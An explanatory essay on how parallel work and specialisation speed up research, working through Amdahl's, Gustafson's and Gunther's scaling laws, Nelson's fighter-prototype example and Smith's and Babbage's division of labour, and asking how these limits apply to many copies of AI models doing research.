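# Parallel work and specialisation as sources of faster progress: human research compared with artificial intelligence

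## What parallel work and specialisation are, and why AI raises the question

Parallel work and specialisation are two ways for a group to get more research done than one person could. In parallel work, many people work at the same time. With specialisation, they split the work by kind, so that one person runs the laboratory and another does the statistics. Modern science depends heavily on both. A few centuries ago, science was the occupation of a small number of scattered scholars, many of whom worked in several subjects. Today it employs millions of people who each know a narrow part of one subject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might speed up technological change, uses an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, or roughly 36-fold over the 85 years. Research effort is the total quantity of research work under way at a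 time, counted in equivalent researchers.

Some AI developers expect to repeat this with software, and much faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a model whose training computers could later run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares this to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, Fortune (2026) reports. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that such a country would still run into physical limits, for instance in building hardware or running biological experiments.

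Science gained more researchers and split into more specialised fields. Whether AI could do the same, faster and to a greater extent, depends a good deal on whether one means the amount of work done or the time it takes to reach a given result.

### The amount of work and the time to a result

Suppose a field trial of a new wheat variety lasts a year from sowing to harvest. If one laboratory can run one such trial in a year, a hundred laboratories can run a hundred. But they cannot finish a single trial in a hundredth of the time, or about four days, because adding laboratories does not make wheat ripen faster.

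Parallelisation means having many workers or processors work at the same time on parts of a problem, or on separate attempts at it. In the wheat example, it raises throughput, the amount of work finished per unit of time across all problems, by a factor of a hundred. It does not shorten the time to result, which is how long one given problem takes from start to finish. That time is limited by the trial's serial depth, the longest chain of steps that must come one after another. Here the chain is sowing, growing and harvesting, which together take a year.

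Higher throughput sometimes shortens the time to a result, which makes the two easy to confuse. Suppose a breeder wants to know which of a hundred varieties of wheat copes best with drought. A laboratory that tests one variety a year needs a century to find out, but the tests don't depend on one another, so a hundred laboratories could finish in a year. Suppose instead that the breeder wants to select over ten generations, choosing the parents of each generation from the previous harvest. Each generation has to wait for the one before, so this takes ten years however many laboratories join in, although the extra ones may help the breeder choose better parents each time.

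The usual measure of the gain is the speed-up, which is the time one worker needs for a job divided by the time the group needs. It is 100 for the hundred varieties and close to 1 for the ten generations. Most research probably lies between the two. For example, if the year in the field is followed by 100 days of measuring the grain, one laboratory needs 465 days. A hundred laboratories that share the measuring need 366 days, a speed-up of about 1.3.

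Even that figure leaves out coordination cost, the time and effort spent dividing work, communicating, and checking and combining results. Somebody has to post the samples, get a hundred laboratories to measure them the same way, and work out why three disagree with the rest.

Specialisation means dividing work so that each worker does, and trains for, only some kinds of task. It usually occurs alongside parallel work, but either can exist without the other. A hundred identical laboratories can work in parallel without any specialisation. If a geneticist finishes before handing over to a soil chemist, who finishes before handing over to a statistician, the team is specialised but no two members work at the same time. Specialisation may make every step better or quicker, but each handover adds coordination work.

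### Why a second discovery is worth less than a second factory

For most goods, doubling the workers and equipment reliably doubles output. In *Paul Romer*, a review of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, Jones (2019) gives the standard argument that a company can make twice as many computers by building an identical factory across the street and filling it with identical workers and materials. Both factories can use the same design because ideas are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Factories, materials and workers' time are rival, so the company needs twice as much of them.

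Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, worked through the case of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte hard disk drive, then builds a factory that turns out 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with a second set of workers brings production to 200,000 drives, with no further engineering. If the firm had instead put 20,000 hours into the design and got a 30-megabyte drive out of it, two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage from twice the inputs. In symbols, let output be F(A, X), where A stands for the stock of ideas and X for all the rival inputs. Then

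F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), and F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

The first equation represents the second factory. The inequality holds because a better design raises output in every factory that uses it, which is why Romer's theory puts ideas at the centre of economic growth.

The argument concerns the use of ideas, though, and doesn't establish how fast A grows when the number of researchers doubles. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that twice the inputs can always make twice the goods, because people can do the same things twice. In research, by contrast, a second team that does the same things as the first produces mostly worthless work, because two copies of a blueprint are no more use than one. Trammell is right to say "mostly", because a second wheat trial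 that reaches the same answer as the first is a useful check, though a fiftieth adds very little.

Adding researchers therefore speeds up progress only to the extent that they do different, useful work whose results can be combined. Economists use "stepping on toes" to mean the progress lost when people working at the same time duplicate or obstruct each other's work. A separate loss, called "fishing out", occurs when the easier advances run out and new ones become harder to make. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI research. Researchers have already learned to remove duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, so those gains cannot be made again. Fishing out would slow a lone researcher just as much, whereas stepping on toes happens only when several people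 work at once.

### How AI workers differ from human ones

Most of the AI workers discussed here are agents, which are AI models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Several agents working on the same task form a multi-agent system, whether or not they communicate with each other.

The most obvious difference is that a trained AI model can be copied. Romer's example of something rival was the ability to add. It belongs to a person, who can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. An AI model's skills are not rival in this sense, because they are stored in its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and a computer can copy those like any other file. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later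 book, pointed out that each copy can begin with everything its predecessors had learned, whereas each person has to start from nothing. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, estimates that it usually takes two to three decades before a person can do productive work, and cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to 18.

Copying a model takes little effort, but running each copy still takes computing power that no other copy can use at the same time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that anyone with enough computing power to train a leading model in 2025 could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. It projects that the number will reach many millions within a few years.

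The number of AI copies is a poor measure of research effort. According to Forethought, the first models able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects models to need less time as the software becomes more efficient, so the number of copies would be most misleading at the beginning.

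AI models can also work faster than people, so they can finish a long chain of reasoning or coding steps sooner. Adding more copies doesn't speed up steps that must be done in order. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month each year. How large the difference might become is much less clear. Amodei gives a figure of 10 to 100 times human speed. Bostrom mentions that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, but this compares components and tells us little about how soon a mind built from them would finish a piece of research. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten steps that depend on physical processes, such as growing wheat.

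Developers also have to divide computing power between running more copies of an AI and running each copy faster. Forethought arrives at millions of copies by assuming that developers use efficiency gains to run more copies rather than to speed up each one. Sotala observed in 2012 that new computing power increasingly came from more processors working in parallel, which do little to speed up a task that cannot be split. Similarly, Trammell points out that experiments in AI research consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More computing power allows more of these experiments to run at once, but shortening each one requires a technical advance such as faster chips.

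AI workers can also have more in common when they start than human workers do. A new colleague in a human laboratory needs months to learn what the group has tried and why it failed. Trammell notes that new instances of a model can begin with identical weights and contexts (the material a model is working with), and that they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. Sotala adds that copies of one mind should misunderstand each other less than people do, because people often attach different concepts to the same words. He also thinks that designers could build such minds without self-interest, so that a group of them would not suffer from members who leave the work to others. This last claim needs more support than the claim that instances can start out identical, because it is about what somebody might build.

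The close resemblance between copies is also a disadvantage. Trammell writes that even if every instance of a model were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He regards this as a severe limitation of present systems, though he expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human ones. His view is compatible with Sotala's, which counts similarity as an advantage. Workers who think alike understand each other's messages more easily, which helps them coordinate, but they are also more likely to have the same ideas and duplicate each other's work. Which effect is larger presumably varies with the task.

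### Faster thinkers, more thinkers and better thinkers

Adding workers is only one way to get more thinking done. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intelligence far beyond the human level could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, but it need not be faster than people at the tasks they can do.

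Parallel work and specialisation belong mainly to the collective form. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter of the book, notes that a collective intelligence can grow by adding members or by organising them better. Science has done both. Bostrom does not count science as a superintelligence, however. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he grants that the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but denies that it is an intellect, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. The example illustrates the distinction between throughput and time to result, because the scientific community produces an enormous amount of work but can take years to answer any one question.

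In theory, the collective form is weaker than the speed form. *Superintelligence 5* lists three handicaps: the task has to split into parts, the parts have to communicate, and the group takes longer to deliver any single item than a comparable but faster mind would. In the guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed looks up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. The guide also argues that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn, in response to the objection that a group brings different knowledge and approaches to a problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, likewise argues that a larger population is a poor substitute for faster minds.

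This comparison assumes that both options are available at the same price, which may well be false. Someone with twice as many chips can immediately run twice as many copies of a model. Making one copy think twice as fast is an engineering problem that buying more chips may not solve. Running more copies therefore deserves attention even if it is worse in principle, because it is easier to buy.

It is harder to say how well additional researchers can substitute for better ones. Standard growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he models two kinds of progress in AI separately. Gains in efficiency let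 the same computers do more of the work that AI can already do, which is like increasing the number of AI researchers. Gains in capability widen the range of research tasks that AI can do.

The objection seems right for tasks that are beyond every student. It is weaker when each student has a small chance of finding the answer and somebody can recognise it, because many attempts might then succeed. Even if many thinkers cannot do something directly, they may be able to bring it about indirectly. In his book, Bostrom distinguishes the direct reach of each form of superintelligence from its indirect reach, and holds that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. For example, a large enough population of ordinary AI researchers might design a faster or better AI.

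## Theory: how much faster many workers can be than one

Using more thinkers instead of faster ones makes sense only while each extra one still adds something to the group. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory of when that happens, because they can count the steps in a program and see which ones have to wait for others. Their formulas apply to people as well as processors, as long as the work has the structure assumed in the formulas.

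### Amdahl's law: a job of fixed size

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against building machines out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions that programs executed were for managing data, which he called housekeeping, and this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping apparently had to happen in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share to 20%, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original level, or about 13%. If a fifth of a job has to run in sequence, the job still takes a fifth of the original time even if the rest is instant, so the speed-up cannot exceed five times. With 13%, the limit is about 7.5 times. Amdahl gave the limit as five to seven times.

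His paper contains no equations, but the argument is easy to write as one. Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a job. A share s of the job has to happen in sequence, and the rest divides evenly among n workers. The group then needs s + (1 − s)/n units of time, so the speed-up is

S(n) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If 95% of the job is divisible, the sequential share s is 0.05. A hundred workers then need 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595 units of time, a speed-up of 16.8. A thousand workers give a speed-up of 19.6. The speed-up cannot exceed 20 with any number of workers, because the sequential 5% always takes the same time.

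Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves at nearly the same rate. This gives fast minds an advantage over numerous ones. If the group of 100 in the example did the sequential 5% twice as fast, its speed-up would rise from 16.8 to 29, a much larger gain than it would get from hiring 900 more people.

Nobody knows s for research. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, supposes that roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each depending on the one before. The speed-up is then limited to tenfold, so a century of progress would take a decade. Liang notes that this is consistent with Amodei's estimate of five to ten years for biology. But the 10% is an illustration, and with 1% the limit would be a hundredfold. The calculation also assumes that AI gets through the chain of insights no faster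 than people do, and Liang accepts that an AI thinking 100 times faster could fit a year of such insights into a few days.

### Gustafson's reply: a job that grows

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported that three physical simulations at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. These speed-ups looked impossible because 0.4% to 0.8% of each program was sequential, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200.

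The explanation is that the problems had grown. Gustafson observed that people with a more powerful computer usually choose a finer grid or more time steps for their simulations, and wait about as long as before. The sequential parts, such as loading the program, take roughly the same time whatever the size of the problem.

Suppose, then, that n workers spend one unit of time on the enlarged job, of which a share s′ goes on sequential steps. A single worker would need s′ for those steps and n(1 − s′) for everybody's share of the rest. Gustafson's scaled speed-up is therefore

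S(n) = s′ + n(1 − s′).

With 100 workers and s′ = 0.05, it comes to 95.05.

This figure is higher than the earlier 16.8 because it describes a larger job. A single worker would take 95.05 units of time to do the enlarged job and would spend 0.05 of them, or about 0.05%, on sequential steps. With that share and 100 workers, Amdahl's formula also gives 95.

Throughput has risen 95-fold, but the time to result has not fallen, because the group takes as long over the enlarged job as one worker took over the original. The group can finish the original job only 16.8 times faster than one worker. Doing 95 times as much work also may not produce 95 times as much knowledge, since the extra grid points may be less interesting than the first ones.

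### Total work and serial depth

A real project seldom consists of one sequential block and one divisible block. Cormen, Leiserson and colleagues (2009), in *Introduction to Algorithms*, represent a job as a network of steps, with an arrow from each step to those that have to wait for it. Let W be the total work, the time one worker needs for all the steps. Let D be the serial depth, the time along the longest chain of arrows. The time T(n) that n workers need obeys two limits:

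T(n) ≥ W/n, and T(n) ≥ D.

The first limit holds because n workers can do at most n days of work in a day, and the second because even an unlimited workforce has to do the steps in the longest chain one after another. Together they imply that the speed-up cannot exceed the smaller of n and W/D. In the textbook's example, a small program has 17 steps of equal length and a longest chain of 8, so no number of processors can make it more than 2.125 times as fast.

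How close a group can get to these limits follows from a short proof that Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, published in 1974. Take steps of one day each and sort them into D layers, so that all the steps in a layer can happen at once. If a layer has k steps, n workers need k/n days for it, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds at most 1 − 1/n of a day per layer, and summing over the layers gives

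T(n) ≤ D + (W − D)/n.

Suppose a project has 10,000 one-day tasks, and its longest chain of dependent tasks is 500 tasks long. A hundred workers need between 500 and 595 days, so their speed-up is between 16.8 and 20. The lower figure matches Amdahl's law, because Brent's formula becomes Amdahl's when s = D/W. Amdahl's law is therefore the worst case for a project with a given serial depth, as long as nobody sits idle while a task is ready. If the tasks are spread evenly along the chain, with 20 on each of the 500 days, 20 workers are enough to achieve the full speed-up of 20. Brent's formula leaves out the time that workers spend communicating.

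Researchers can sometimes shorten a chain of experiments by running possible next steps before they know which ones they will need. Suppose each experiment has two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. One laboratory would need ten rounds to complete a chain of ten experiments. A large enough group could finish in one round by running every experiment that might be needed, but this would take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments instead of ten. In one round, a hundred laboratories can cover only six steps of the chain, and a million can cover 19. This approach also works only if researchers can list the possible next experiments in advance, which is least likely when the results are surprising.

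### Coordination can make a larger group slower

So far nobody has had to talk to anybody. In his 1975 book on software projects, the computer scientist Fred Brooks pointed out that if every member of a group of n has to coordinate with every other, there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs to keep in contact. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so ten times the staff means 110 times the communication. His best-known conclusion, which became known as Brooks's law, is that "adding more manpower to a late software project makes it later".

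Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, combines this loss with Amdahl's in what he calls the universal scalability law:

S(n) = n / (1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1)).

Here σ is the sequential share of the job, including time spent queueing for anything the workers share, and κ measures the time spent keeping each pair of workers consistent with each other. The formula reduces to Amdahl's law if κ is zero. When κ is positive, the speed-up peaks at √((1 − σ)/κ) workers, and adding more slows the job down.

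For example, take a job that needs 10,000 hours from one person, 5% of it sequential, and suppose that each member of the group has to spend one hour with every other member. Then σ is 0.05 and κ is 0.0001, and a group of n needs

500 + 9,500/n + (n − 1) hours.

The speed-up peaks at √9,500, or about 97 people, who finish in 694 hours, 14.4 times as fast as one person. A thousand people each spend 999 hours in meetings and finish later than ten people would, and ten thousand take longer than one person working alone.

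| Workers | Amdahl, 5% sequential | Gustafson, 5% sequential | Gunther, with one hour per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 9,500 | 0.95 |

The last column depends on the assumption that each person must deal with all the others, which organisations try to avoid. If each member needs an hour with only ten colleagues, however large the group, a thousand people reach a speed-up of 19.2 instead of 6.6. Gunther's examples, which come from computing, differ in whether the assumption holds. Processors can search text in parallel or read from a database without dealing with all the others, but when they update shared records, each processor must be kept up to date with the others' changes. By analogy, a thousand researchers can read the same literature without getting in each other's way, but a thousand programmers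 would struggle to edit the same program.

Faster communication would increase the best group size, but only in proportion to the square root of the gain in speed. If AI copies could communicate in 36 seconds what takes two people an hour, communication would be 100 times faster and the best group size would rise tenfold, to about 975. The speed-up would rise only from 14.4 to about 19, because the sequential 5% of the work would then be the main limit.

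Liang uses a similar model for teams of people who each direct AI agents. One part of the time to finish shrinks as the team grows, and another part grows because colleagues have to integrate everything the agents produce. In his example, the best team size falls from 100 people without AI to 18 people whose agents multiply their output tenfold, and the shortest possible time falls from 100 units to 55. Most of the fall in team size comes from his assumption that the agents leave only a tenth as much work for people to do, which alone would bring the best size down to 32. The rest comes from the extra integration work, which Liang emphasises. He chose these values to illustrate the model, so they are not a guide to how large a real team should be.

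### When one success is enough

Some research consists of looking for something, and it is enough if one person finds it. Parallel work is at its best here. Suppose that a lone searcher needs 100 years on average, and that the search is memoryless, which means that the chance of success tomorrow is the same however long the search has lasted. The probability that the searcher has found nothing after t years is e^(−t/100). For n independent searchers, the probability that all of them have failed is this number multiplied by itself n times:

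(e^(−t/100))^n = e^(−nt/100).

But that is also the formula for a single searcher who needs 100/n years on average. A hundred searchers therefore take one year on average to find the first success, and there is no limit to the speed-up. Here the time to a result falls in proportion to the increase in throughput.

Small departures from the assumption matter once the group is large. If every searcher first spends a year building equipment and then needs 99 more years on average, one searcher takes 100 years and a hundred searchers take 1.99, a speed-up of about 50. Adding more searchers can never raise the speed-up above 100, because the year of building remains. Learning has a similar effect, because a lone searcher making a hundredth attempt can learn from 99 failures, which is impossible when a hundred searchers make their first attempts at the same time.

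A parallel search with n processors can appear to be more than n times as fast as a search with one. Lecture notes from Stony Brook University give the example of 100 processors searching a list of 200 places for one item, with each processor checking two places. If the item is in place 151, a single processor starting at the beginning needs 151 steps, and the group needs one. That result depends on luck. Averaged over all 200 places, the single processor needs 100.5 steps and the group needs 1.5, so the group is 67 times as fast.

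The calculation is different when ideas succeed to varying degrees and the group wants the best one it can get. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 100 ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.85 above it. This hundredfold increase in attempts raises the best result by about 1.35 standard deviations. The next hundredfold increase, to a million, adds only about one more.

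How discouraging these diminishing returns are depends on how much an extra standard deviation is worth. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that the most profitable tenth of innovations account for between 48% and 93% of all profits in the samples that he and a colleague studied. He models payoffs with a log-normal distribution, in which each extra standard deviation multiplies the payoff by a constant. That constant is ten in his simulations, so the best of 10,000 attempts, at 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, pays about 22 times as much as the best of 100, at 2.5. The payoff still grows more slowly than the number of attempts, but a 22-fold improvement could easily be worth paying for. The calculation assumes that the group can recognise its best idea among the 10,000 at no cost.

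### How much searchers duplicate each other

A lone researcher can avoid repeating an approach, but researchers who never talk to each other may duplicate each other's work. Suppose there are 100 possible approaches and each of 100 researchers picks one at random. The chance that a particular researcher misses a particular approach is 0.99, so the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99^100, or 0.366. On average, they try about 63 approaches and leave 37 untried. Scherer found nearly the same in a simulation of 100 darts thrown at a board of 100 cells, where about 36 throws hit a cell that an earlier throw had already hit. Two hundred researchers would cover about 87 approaches on average, and covering all 100 would take an average of about 519 researchers.

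Researchers who share preferences cover fewer approaches than those who choose at random. If nine in ten favour the same half of the approaches, a hundred researchers cover only about 51 approaches. Scherer gives the example of an organisation that runs many projects but prefers certain broad technical approaches. Copies of one AI model could also cover fewer approaches because they are similar.

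With a shared list, the hundred researchers would cover all 100 approaches, and keeping a list takes little work compared with doing the research. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, a study of how researchers choose projects, observes that many of the possible ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge, so in those cases somebody could write the list. Rivalry between researchers often prevents this. In the model of *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing firms may duplicate too much. A second attempt is useful when a sound approach can fail through bad luck or poor execution. If each team has an even chance of making it work, a second team raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. Economists summarise the losses from duplication in a single number, the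 parallelisation exponent, which they estimate from historical data.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft: when parallel paths pay

The economist Richard Nelson, then at the RAND Corporation, asked when an air force should pay for several competing designs at once. In an example from his 1961 paper, as set out by Scherer, each prototype of a new fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. With probability 0.4 it is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. With probability 0.6 it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds one or more prototypes at the same time, then completes a good one if it has one and otherwise a poor one.

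With n prototypes, the chance that all are poor is 0.6^n. For a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. A second prototype raises the chance of having a good design from 40% to 64%. Because a good design saves $50 million, this saves $12 million on average, and the prototype costs $10 million. A third raises the chance by another 14 percentage points, which saves about $7 million, less than the prototype costs. But it also saves time, and Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs the air force $1 million. The last row of the table shows an alternative that Scherer added, in which the air force builds prototypes one at a time and stops at the first good one, or after the third.

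| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to 3, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes are cheaper and quicker than one, and three are best when delay is counted as a cost. No number of prototypes can bring the time below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and then 20 of development. The largest possible speed-up is therefore 1.45. Parallel work here mostly improves the choice of design.

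In an earlier version of the analysis, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel paths are most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, when it is uncertain which approach is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In the example, if a prototype cost $15 million, the second would no longer save more money than it cost, though it might still be worth having for the time it saves.

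Scherer objected that Nelson compared parallel paths only with a single path and left out the option of trying designs in turn, which is the cheapest in the table and also the slowest. In further calculations, Scherer found that spreading trials over two periods was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, while a third or fourth period added little. Learning from failures favours trying designs in turn, but parallel projects become more competitive if they can learn from each other while they are running.

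### Which assumptions fit research

Nelson's model suits research better than Amdahl's in one important respect, since nobody in it knows at the start which path will work. Amdahl's law and the limits on work and serial depth require a list of steps and their order. A programmer can write such a list, but a researcher usually learns which chain of steps was the longest only after finishing it, because each result changes which experiments are worth doing next. The two limits still hold, but they are hard to use for prediction.

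Nelson's model rests on the doubtful assumption that an early, cheap stage reveals which designs are good. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, studied 21 projects and found that a fairly slow rate of learning explained their choices and outcomes better than a rapid one. If teams learn slowly, they have to develop several approaches extensively before they can drop any, which makes parallel paths expensive.

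The memoryless search fits best where attempts are short, similar and easy to check, as in screening chemical compounds, and badly where each attempt builds on the last, which probably describes most theoretical work. Gunther's law is realistic for people who all have to change the same thing, such as a large program, but it underestimates the speedup for laboratories that mostly read each other's papers.

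All these models also treat workers as interchangeable. Their formulas cover a hundred identical workers sharing a job, but not a worker who does one part of it ten times better than the others.

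## Theory: why specialisation raises output, and whether the reasons apply to AI

Workers who concentrate on one part of a job usually become better at it than those who do every part. In the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a small factory where ten men made pins. They split the work into about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it and grinding the point, and some of the men did two or three of these. Together they could make about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith was certain that an untrained man working alone could not make twenty in a day, and thought he might not make even one.

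These figures imply that output per person rose at least 240-fold, but the lone man, unlike the ten in the factory, has never learned to make pins or use the machinery. A fairer comparison would be with a trained pin-maker who does all eighteen operations with the same equipment, but Smith gives no figure for that.

### Practice, switching and invention

Smith attributed the gain from specialisation to practice, to the time saved by not switching between jobs, and to the invention of machines. To show the effect of practice, he compared how many nails different workers could make in a day. A blacksmith who had never made nails managed 200 or 300 bad ones, one who made them occasionally managed 800 to 1,000, and boys who had never done any other work could make more than 2,300. The boys and the occasional nail-maker both knew the trade, so making only nails multiplied output by between two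 and three.

A worker who switches tasks loses time changing places and tools. Smith's example is a country weaver who also farms and has to walk between the loom and the field. He added that people tend to dawdle when they begin something new.

Smith argued that specialisation also leads to the invention of machines, because somebody who thinks about one simple operation all day is likely to find an easier way of doing it. His example is a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and tied a string to the valve so that the engine would do it for him. This gain differs from the other two because it comes from an idea, which anybody with a similar engine can copy.

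Smith thought that science benefits from the division of labour in the same way as other work. But he also credited some inventions to "philosophers", whose trade was to observe everything, and this breadth let them combine ideas from very different subjects.

### Babbage: paying for rare skill only where the work needs it

In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, the mathematician Charles Babbage (1832) argued that Smith had left out the most important cause. If one person does a whole job, that person must be skilled enough for its hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy steps. Dividing the job lets the employer buy only as much skill as each step requires. Babbage acknowledged that the Italian economist Gioja had stated the principle in 1815.

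In the English pin trade, a pound of pins took about 7.7 hours of labour and cost 12.87 pence in wages. More than half that time went on fixing the heads, which women did for 15 pence a day. The man who whitened the pins earned 72 pence a day. Babbage calculated that if this man made the whole pin, working as fast as the specialists at every step, the labour would cost 46.14 pence, about 3.6 times as much. Specialisation therefore lets the factory make about 3.6 times as many pins for the same wages, even if it makes no one faster.

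Babbage's example of divided mental work was a set of mathematical tables that the French government commissioned during the Revolution. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the project, realised that he would probably not live to finish it even with three or four skilled helpers. According to an account that Babbage quotes, de Prony then opened Smith's book in a shop, came across the chapter about pins, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

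The method relied on differences between neighbouring entries in a table. In the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the gaps are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. Someone who knows the first square, the first gap and the constant 2 can continue the table by addition alone. De Prony had five or six leading mathematicians choose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned the formulas into starting numbers and checked the results. Another 60 to 80 people did the adding and subtracting. Nine in ten of them knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. The finished tables filled seventeen large volumes.

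The division of labour made much more parallel work possible. De Prony's original plan could use only four or five people, because it required skills that few people had. The new plan employed between 72 and 94. Babbage expected a calculating machine to eventually replace the 60 to 80 people who did the adding, which would have been difficult if every mathematician had done some of it.

### Becker and Murphy: how far to divide

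Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far work can be divided, since a village cannot keep a full-time nail-maker busy. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, objected that large cities have many children's doctors with much the same skills, who could each specialise in a different disease if market size were the only limit. They argued that doctors don't divide the work this way because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to see several specialists, who would then have to coordinate the treatment.

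In their model, a product requires a large number of tasks, all of them essential. A team of n workers, identical at the start, divides the tasks equally. Each worker spends part of the time learning the tasks and the rest doing them. In a team of four, each person has a quarter of the tasks and therefore four times as long to learn and practise each one. If skill grows with the square root of learning time, everyone becomes twice as productive. In general, output per worker rises as n^θ, where θ measures how much learning time improves skill. Against this, Becker and Murphy set a coordination cost for each worker that also rises with n. Net output per worker is

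y(n) = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β.

Here A is the level of technology, H is the general knowledge that workers bring with them, and γ measures how much that knowledge helps. The size of the coordination cost is λ, and β determines how fast it grows. If β is larger than θ, coordination eventually costs more than further division gains, and the best number of specialists is

n* = (θ·A·H^γ / (β·λ))^(1/(β − θ)).

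For illustration, let A·H^γ = 1, θ = 0.5, β = 1 and λ = 0.05, so that y = √n − 0.05n.

| Specialists in the team | Output per worker before coordination | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 225 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The best team has 100 specialists, each about five times as productive as a person working alone. If coordinating a team of a given size uses up half as much output, the best number rises to 400 and net output per worker doubles, to about ten times that of a person working alone. Coordination still uses up half of what the team produces, because the larger team divides the work more finely.

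More knowledge has a similar effect. Doubling A·H^γ, with λ back at 0.05, also raises the best number to 400. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why more doctors became specialists. Probably no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, but over 75% of American doctors were by the time Becker and Murphy wrote. As knowledge grows, researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute, which economists call the burden of knowledge.

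The limit restricts how finely a team can divide its work, not how many people can work at once. Ten thousand people could still do so in 100 teams of 100. In Gunther's model of communication between pairs, by contrast, every extra worker adds to the communication required.

### Training once for every copy

In Becker and Murphy's model, specialisation raises output because each person has to do their own learning in a limited working life. Suppose a statistical method takes 1,000 hours to learn, and each of 1,000 researchers needs it for one hour a year. If they all learn it, they spend a million hours learning. If one specialist learns it and does the work for everybody, the learning takes 1,000 hours, but there are about 1,000 handovers a year. AI developers can train a model in the method once and then copy the model, which saves as much learning without any handovers.

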